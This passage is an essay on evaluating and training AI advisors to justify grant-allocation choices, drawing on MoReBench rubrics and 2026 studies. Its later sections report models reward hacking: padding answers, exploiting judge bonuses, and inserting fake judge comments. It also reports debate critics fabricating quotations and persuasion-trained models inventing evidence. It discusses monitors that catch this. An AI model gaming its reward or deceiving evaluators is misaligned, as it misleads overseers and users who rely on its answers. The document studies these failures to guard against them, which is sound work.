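A rubric that rewarded one conclusion over another would be useless for contested choices. Chiu and colleagues tested for this with 30 dilemmas. For each dilemma, one group of experts wrote a high-quality essay arguing for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group argued for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

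This is encouraging, but the test could miss biases in individual rubrics. Suppose the climbing rubric favours turning back by 20 points, and other rubrics favour one side of their own dilemmas just as strongly. Because chance decided which side the first group argued, each group would have the favoured side about half the time, and the two averages would still be close. A better test would compare several pairs of essays on the same dilemma and check whether essays for one conclusion consistently score higher.

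Essays that experts wrote to the standard of a trained philosopher also scored low. If 0.53 means 53% of the available weight, good essays of about 500 words missed nearly half of the rubrics' criteria by weight. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary, the rubrics can be used to separate bad reasoning from good, but it is hard to use them to separate medium from high quality. The researchers' instructions defined low quality as reasoning like an average middle-school pupil's and medium as reasoning like a college student's. A foundation comparing two modern advisors would mostly need to separate medium from high quality.

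### The reply by Zhu and Lazar

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark made models look worse than they are. Lazar is the philosopher whose account of legitimate power supports the second view. One of their objections is that the experts wrote rubrics while the models wrote answers, which are different tasks. A good answer follows one line of argument and leaves some considerations out, whereas a rubric should list them all.

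They therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and used *MoReBench*'s judge model to check which of the experts' criteria also appeared in the models' rubrics. The table shows the results for five of the seven models as shares of the total weight.

| Model | Captured by its rubric | Score of its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
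| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 54% |

The three frontier models at the top of the table captured most of the considerations that the experts thought important, but Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, also captured 81% of them. Either this knowledge is now very common or the test is easy to pass. Long lists probably help, since the test did not correct for length. In one sample, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, compared with the experts' 23.

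Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule on generality because they fitted only one line of argument. For example, in a dilemma about whether to take medication that a therapist had recommended, one criterion required the response to explain that refusing would leave the therapist "with an unclear path forward". Many good answers would never mention this. The climbing rubric has a similar problem. It gives 2 points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, although the dilemma describes Alex only as the most reliable.

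GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and found that 44% broke the rule. It proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. To meet the new version of the therapist criterion, a response only has to address the practical implications of declining medication. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The figure of 44% depends on the judge. Three judge models checked a sample of the experts' criteria and failed 30%, 43% and 48% of them, and all three agreed on only 24%. AI-written criteria did better, but GPT-5.4, the strictest judge, still failed 31%.

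The reply supports only the conclusion that the models can name most of the considerations that experts name, not that they reason well. The rewritten criteria can't help anyone choose between answers, because almost every answer meets them. In a check, five models met between 52% and 59% of the criteria that needed rewriting, and at least 94% of the new versions. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro and only a point behind Claude Opus 4.6.

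There is stronger evidence that scores depend on how the test is designed. Rewording fewer than half of the criteria raised the average score by 18.4 points, more than the 11.7 points that had originally separated the best and worst of the 13 models. RIET Lab similarly reports that output format and task framing explained much of the low scores of twelve frontier models on a small benchmark on applying moral principles.

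Making criteria more general can also leave out important considerations. In a dilemma about whether a journalist should write a feature on a band whose singer faces misconduct allegations, the experts' rubric included a criterion for whether the response mentioned that someone else might write it anyway, but GPT-5.4's rubric did not. Funders likewise consider whether another donor would pay for a programme, and the answer can decide a grant. A strict rule that criteria be general could exclude this kind of point because many otherwise good answers omit it.

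### A sample rubric for a grant recommendation

The rubric below is an untested illustration for the foundation's choice between malaria medicine and clubfoot treatment. It has one criterion from each of the four views.

| View | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | States the value weights and shows the calculation | +3 |
| Second | Tells the charity that loses out what new evidence would change the decision | +2 |
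| Third | Says which values would favour the other option | +3 |
| Fourth | Makes a dated forecast that someone can check | +2 |

Here are two short justifications for the same recommendation.

**Memo A:** "We recommend malaria medicine. A child who dies loses everything life could have offered, while a child with clubfoot can still grow up, learn and make friends. We would reconsider if clubfoot treatment cost less than $1,000 per child. We expect the malaria programme to reach 80% of children in the district by December 2027."

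**Memo B:** "We recommend malaria medicine. With $10,000, we can avert two deaths or correct eight cases of clubfoot. We count a death averted as 100 and a corrected case as 20, which gives 200 for malaria medicine and 160 for clubfoot treatment. If you value a corrected case at more than a quarter of a death averted, clubfoot treatment is the better choice."

Memo A meets the second and fourth criteria and earns 4 of 10 points, for a score of 40. Memo B meets the first and third and scores 60. A trustee might find this useful because it shows that Memo A needs a calculation, and that Memo B needs a forecast and something to tell the clubfoot charity.

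The second criterion leaves out the main requirement of the view it represents, that the people who lose out could accept the reason. A judge can easily check whether a memo mentions new evidence, but it is much harder to answer yes or no on whether a parent could accept a reason. People who write rubrics will often be tempted to replace what matters with what they can check.

### Listing considerations and weighing them

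Suppose Memo A included one more sentence: "People who care more about disability may disagree." A judge would probably accept this as meeting the third criterion, raising the memo's score to 70, ahead of Memo B. Yet the sentence leaves out how much more people would have to care, which a trustee needs to know. Memo B would also keep its 60 points if its first sentence recommended clubfoot treatment, even though malaria medicine comes out ahead in its own calculation.

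Real rubrics have the same weakness. In the climbing rubric, ten of the 20 criteria, worth 24 of the 51 points, check only whether the response makes a particular point, such as that turning back would put grant funding at risk. Only one criterion, worth 3 points, requires the response to weigh two values against each other. All seven criteria under "logical process" are among those ten, so a response with sound logic may score low on that dimension because it left out some consequences.

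The climbing rubric does include a criterion for whether the response explains how its conclusion follows from its reasoning, but a judge can answer yes even when the explanation is poor. Zhu and Lazar accept that current rubrics cannot test whether a recommendation coheres with the argument for it. For a grant, part of this test is easy, since a spreadsheet can show whether the stated weights and costs lead to the stated choice. The rest requires a reader to follow the whole argument.

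### Whose values the weights express

If the author of the sample rubric had given 2 points to the first and third criteria and 3 points to the others, Memo A would have scored 60 and Memo B 40, with no change to either memo. Someone who thinks people who lose out deserve an answer could reasonably prefer those weights, while someone who cares most about open calculation could prefer the original ones. Because people disagree about what makes a justification good, the score depends on who wrote the rubric.

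The climbing rubric also favors some of the four views over others. It gives 8 of its 51 points for stating a clear conclusion, explaining how the reasoning supports it and confirming that it fits the values discussed. An advisor that followed the third view and left the choice to the climbers could lose all 8. *MoReBench* allows criteria that accept an account of the trade-offs instead of a verdict, but this rubric has none. It also has no criterion about what Alex wants, so an advisor that asked would get no points for doing so.

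A foundation can treat these weights like the value weights in a cost-effectiveness analysis. It can publish them, let supporters of each view propose their own, and check whether the ranking of advisors changes. If the ranking changes, the foundation should decide which qualities it wants most before it picks an advisor.

### The judge model's own biases

Even a rubric with perfect criteria would need a reliable judge. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that judge models tended to favour longer answers, and that their preference between two answers could change when the order was reversed. Yes-or-no criteria avoid the order problem, but a judge can still easily apply them too generously.

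The Unjournal pays experts to review research in economics and policy, and it wants to compare their reviews with those of language models. Its *Grant Proposal* describes a pilot in which GPT-5 Pro judged how well a model's criticisms matched the experts'. For one paper, the experts had found a unit conversion error, while the model had criticised the wording of a question, yet GPT-5 Pro reported a 90% match. A judge this lenient would also pass a memo that mentioned costs somewhere when the criterion required the cost per child.

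Judges may also favour their own writing, though *MoReBench*'s judge, GPT-oss-120b, shows no sign of this. When Zhu and Lazar had it grade its own answers under the original rubrics, it gave them 70.2, slightly below the average for the other models.

A foundation can have people regrade a random sample of the judge's verdicts, as Chiu and colleagues did. It should look for mistakes that lean in the same direction, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many criteria. These one-directional mistakes matter more if a developer trains an advisor on the scores, because the advisor can learn to exploit the mistakes.

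### Other ways to grade reasons

One alternative is to compare an advisor's whole assessment with those of experts. The Unjournal did this for 55 papers in a pilot, and GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings correlated with the experts' at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on what they were rating. The Unjournal warns that nobody has carefully vetted these results. On one paper about forests, the experts' rating was at the 50th percentile and GPT-5 Pro's was at the 87th, even though the judge reported that the model had found 88% of the experts' criticisms. The judge may have exaggerated the overlap again, but two reviewers can also list the same flaws and disagree about how much they matter, which a checklist of flaws would miss. Expert review is also expensive, at about $1,700 for a package with two reviewers.

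Another option is to fix the values first and grade how well the advisor applies them. *MoReBench* includes 150 dilemmas that require the model to reason within one of five moral theories, with criteria written by experts for that theory. Models averaged 66% on Kantian ethics, which is based on duties, 65% on utilitarianism, 58% on virtue ethics, and 57% on a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. The researchers interpret this as partiality towards certain theories, though the criteria for the other theories may have been harder to meet. A foundation could do the same by giving an advisor its published weights and grading only whether the memo follows from them. This wouldn't test whether the weights are good, but the judge would have a much clearer question to answer.

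A third method is to ask people with opposed values to review the same memo. The foundation could recruit some reviewers who would fund malaria medicine and some who would fund clubfoot treatment, and ask both groups to rate how accurate the memo is and how fairly it describes their side. The memo's grade should be the lower of the two groups' average ratings. A memo that gets 9 out of 10 from one side and 3 from the other has the same overall average as one that gets 6 from both, but the second is more satisfactory to people who disagree with it.

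Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on X, generally shows a note only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, a language model wrote statements for British groups whose members disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. This suggests that people with different opinions can agree on which of two texts is better, but they may prefer vague statements because these contain little to object to.

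No published trial seems to have tested this method with grant recommendations. A foundation that tried it could guard against vagueness by also requiring the memo to state its weights and break-even value. The foundation would still have to decide who sits in each group. Donors with opposed values might both approve of a memo that the parents of an untreated child would reject, so the foundation should include people in the parents' position among the reviewers.

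## Whether models can be trained to justify well

A developer who can grade justifications can use the grades to train an advisor as well as to choose one. The rubric has to be more reliable for training than for a single comparison, because the model learns to do whatever earns points, even when the judge awards them by mistake.

### Learning from scores instead of answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics, the score can depend only on whether the final answer is correct. For questions without a correct answer, many developers now have a judge model score responses against a rubric.

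Suppose a developer asks an advisor to choose between malaria medicine and clubfoot treatment, and samples four memos. A judge model scores them 40, 60, 60 and 80 using the four-criterion rubric from the previous section. A common training method, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the average (60) from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation (about 14). The highest-scoring memo gets +1.4, the lowest-scoring gets −1.4 and the other two get 0. Training then makes the advisor more likely to write what is in the highest-scoring memo and less likely to write what is in the lowest-scoring one. The developer repeats this process over thousands of questions.

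The model isn't shown why one memo scored 80. Training reinforces whatever made the memo win, whether that was a calculation or a vague sentence that the judge mistook for a break-even value. The second case is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on about 12,500 medical questions, using GPT-oss-120b, the judge model from *MoReBench*, to score its answers against a rubric. Three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the untrained version. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

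On seven-point scales, training raised ratings for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered those for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The ratings came from models, not doctors, though on individual criteria the models agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

One possible cause is a judge that misapplies the rubric. To study this, Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and looked at the criteria each model had newly learned to satisfy. All three stronger judges rejected 39% of the new credits GPT-4o-mini awarded early in the medical training, and 65% by the end. When GPT-oss-120b was the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

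The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. In grant advice, a judge might credit a memo for giving "the cost per child and its source" when the memo gave only the cost.

A better judge cannot fix a rubric that leaves things out, and the 85.8% and 78.4% come from training with the better judge. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, answers met more of the "include this" criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the "avoid this" criteria. They also grew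 longer and contained more false claims. This correlation doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, but many rubrics have the same imbalance. In *MoReBench*'s climbing rubric, the two criteria that penalise mistakes carry 6 of the 51 points. The sample grant rubric has no such criteria.

### Making up for the crucial point

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts much of the blame on how most developers combine criteria. They score each one separately and add up the points, so a model that misses the crucial criterion can earn the points back with advice nobody asked for. In one emergency, a model trained this way wrote 2,165 characters before telling the user to call 911. When another user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the advice to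 seek care not be buried in a long text.

Before any training, the team found this incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. A model could therefore increase its reward by dropping the key advice and mentioning one more test or condition.

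The researchers then trained models with several versions of the reward. Coverage in the table is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training.

| How the criteria became a reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Scored separately and added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
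| Added up, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, each counting only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with a condition that cancels each group | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Judge reads the whole list and gives one score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping works because it stops rewarding the model for meeting only some of the criteria in a group. Suppose three criteria are worth 2 points each. If they are scored separately, meeting one always earns 2 points, but if they are grouped, meeting one earns 6 points when the other two are also met and nothing otherwise. If the model meets each of the other two 10% of the time, independently, the expected gain from meeting the third is 0.06 points. At 90% the expected gain is 4.86 points, so the model does best by completing a group it has nearly finished.

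Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, whereas making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. The method of adding up points therefore explains part of the loss, but not all of it, since every trained model in the table remains well below the untrained one on appropriateness. Points still add up across groups, and even the model trained on the rewritten groups wrote answers more than three times as long as before training.

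The damage also depends on the subject. When the criteria were added up, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. In medicine, where the drop was largest, a response could meet many of the criteria by mentioning something. Rubrics for grant advice could easily have similar criteria, since "mentions the charity's costs" is simpler to write and check than "uses the costs correctly".

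### Dropping criteria and putting essentials first

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried removing a random share of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same question are still judged on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. If a model has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary because one criterion rewards good organisation, that habit no longer reliably earns a reward.

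They tracked the problem by having a stronger judge grade the model every 20 steps. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, raising the stronger judge's score late in training by up to 3 percentage points in medicine and 7 in science. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the larger of the main models lost 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

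The method works less well when two criteria reward nearly the same thing. If each has an independent 50% chance of being removed, both are removed only 25% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same shortcut. Removing such criteria together improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did slightly worse than using no remedy.

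*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which one model extracts a value from the answer, such as a number or a date, and an ordinary program checks it. A judge scores only the criteria that a program cannot check. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward, however many extras it includes. With each of three sets of training data, this method beat training on the final answer alone, by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 tests. The tasks were questions about images, and most had a right answer, so the result may not carry over to advice. The method does suit grant memos, because a program can check their arithmetic but not their value judgments.

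### Catching reward hacking during training

Developers could also watch for reward hacking and stop training in time. To test this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known weaknesses in a judge. The judge gave a bonus for particular words, good wishes, self-praise or a particular format, and a model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. On health questions, the model began to exploit good wishes around step 68 and self-praise around step 460. Exploitation generally spread fastest when the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers. This is worrying for advice, since a confident tone or a section headed "Other perspectives" often accompanies good work.

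Exploiting the judge lowered the model's score on a health test. Training with an unbiased judge raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent that reads samples from the training run and compares early answers with late ones. The agent had access to the questions, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not to which part of the score came from the bonus. It detected the hacking in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step in isolation, missed three of the six. These experiments planted one weakness in the judge at a time, whereas real judges have many at once.

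Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. When this likelihood stopped rising, the stronger judges' scores had usually stopped rising too, while the training judge's scores were still going up.

### What training on grant advice might over-reward

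No published study seems to have trained a model to give and justify allocation advice. The fine-tuning on kidney choices described earlier taught models to match people's choices of patient, but not to justify them. This section therefore uses evidence from other subjects.

The clearest risk is that memos become too long. A memo can mention the funder's strategy, the charity's history, the local government's views and the risk of currency changes, and any of these might meet a criterion in the rubric. If the rubric doesn't penalise irrelevant material, the advisor has no reason to leave any of them out. Trustees might then have to read several pages to find the sentence they most need, such as "this recommendation flips if treatment costs 10% less".

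Another risk is that models will make a show of balance. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present several reasonable perspectives on a question. The reward depended mainly on how many perspectives from a human-reviewed list an answer matched and how little it repeated itself. One trained model scored an average of 46.7 for covering those perspectives, compared with 27.2 when the researchers simply asked the untrained model for several perspectives.

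Supporters of the third view would welcome an advisor that leaves out fewer perspectives. But like the rubrics discussed earlier, this reward gives credit for listing perspectives, not for showing how much weight each would need to change the recommendation.

Training may also reward a confident tone. In the closest study to allocation advice, *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic books and used a logic program to check that each forced a choice between two duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned moral theory. The model then judged its own arguments, comparing every pair in both orders, and training favoured the winning arguments.

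Before training, the model agreed with human ratings of argument quality 78.5% of the time when it picked the same winner with the arguments in either order. But the winning arguments tended to use more words like "must" and "should", and the trained model also used these words more. The next table compares the model's performance on other tests before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
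| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgments did not improve. Trustees could easily mistake this for progress, especially if they had tested their advisor by swapping the order of the options. They might also lose useful advice, since "it depends on how you value disability" is indirect but sometimes the best answer available. However, the model recognised slightly more of the hard dilemmas as ambiguous than it had before training. It was also very small, and a larger model might respond differently to the training.

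*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes another experiment, which rewards models for their moral reasoning as they play the prisoner's dilemma. A judge scores the reasoning from 0 to 4. The researchers did not check these scores against human moral judgements, so higher scores would not show that the reasoning had improved.

### Debate and critique

A judge might be harder to fool if someone pointed out the flaws in each answer. In debate training, a solver proposes an answer, a critic attacks it, and a judge decides whether it stands. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A single model learned to play both solver and critic, and the judge was a weaker model that never saw the correct answers. If the judge's votes gave the solver a score of 0.75, the critic got the remaining 0.25.

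Without a critic, the solver soon learned to insert fake comments from the judge into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

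The critics learned to cheat too. In early trials, the judge favoured length, so they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference because it was rewarded for attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics often made up quotations and attributed them to the solution.

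Kenton and colleagues warn that debate may work differently for value judgements, and the malaria example suggests why. An honest critic has little to say against a correct proof, but can always object to a memo recommending malaria medicine that eight children would otherwise have walked without pain. That is a good argument, but it isn't evidence that the memo is bad, so the judge would have to choose between two sound cases, probably on style. For allocation advice, the critic should therefore earn points only for faults that someone can check, such as a wrong total or the omission of a common set of values that would reverse the recommendation.

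Other recent methods don't fill this gap. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) and *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) train a model to handle disagreement from other copies of itself, but both check its final answers against known ones. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) avoids the need for known answers by turning open-ended tasks into a game in which fixed rules decide the winner. To use this for allocation advice, someone would first have to invent a game in which better justifications win.

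### Training that makes models more convincing

The simplest way to train an advisor would be to reward it when people accept its advice. A company selling software to foundations might do this unintentionally if it trained its model on which recommendations trustees approved.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, show what models can learn from such a reward. They gave small models the evidence from historical London trials and had them act as prosecutors. Another model played a juror who initially thought conviction 10% likely. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's estimate rose over three rounds. One model raised the estimate by 0.49 on average before training and by 0.86 afterwards, close to the maximum. But it also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. Across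 the models, the number of different misleading or coercive tactics per trial rose by more than 25%.

Honest methods such as logical argument also moved the juror, but the reward was the same for honest and misleading methods. The effect of telling the models which tactics were off limits faded as training went on. A model trained to recognise invented evidence became almost perfect at spotting it but used about as many misleading tactics as before. Penalising these tactics directly worked better. It cut them by 57% in the smaller of the two main models, though that model's persuasiveness then improved by only 27%. Invented evidence and other distortions were harder to remove than threats and pressure.

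The juror was a model, but people can be misled too. In an earlier study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but did not make them correct more often. The researchers could measure the difference because the questions had correct answers. Grant advice has no verifiable best answer, so rising approval from trustees would not show whether the memos had become wiser or only more persuasive.

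### Rewards that could resist these problems

Some signals for allocation advice would be harder to earn with length, balance or tone:

- **The arithmetic.** A program checks that the stated costs and value weights lead to the stated recommendation. As in Yu and colleagues' method, a memo that fails gets no reward for anything else.
- **Changing the weights.** The developer turns the earlier audit into a reward. The advisor earns it only if its recommendation switches from malaria medicine to clubfoot treatment when the value of a corrected case rises from 20 to 30.
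- **Break-even values.** A program calculates the correct figure and compares it with the one in the memo. A general remark that others may disagree earns nothing.
- **Forecasts.** The advisor's forecasting scores become part of the reward, though waiting for results makes this slow.

A developer could group the first three criteria so that a memo gets credit only if it meets all of them. Another criterion could penalise material that would not change the decision. None of these criteria requires anyone to decide how much a corrected foot is worth.

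The tests also leave out much of what makes a justification good. An advisor could pass every one while ignoring fairness, or while giving the parents of an untreated child only a number. Ratings from people with opposed values, as suggested earlier, could catch some of these failures, but if those ratings became the reward, the advisor might learn to win over the raters rather than justify its choices well. It would be safer to keep the ratings out of training and collect them at intervals, as Yang and colleagues did with their stronger judge. If the training score kept rising while these ratings fell, the developer would know to stop training.
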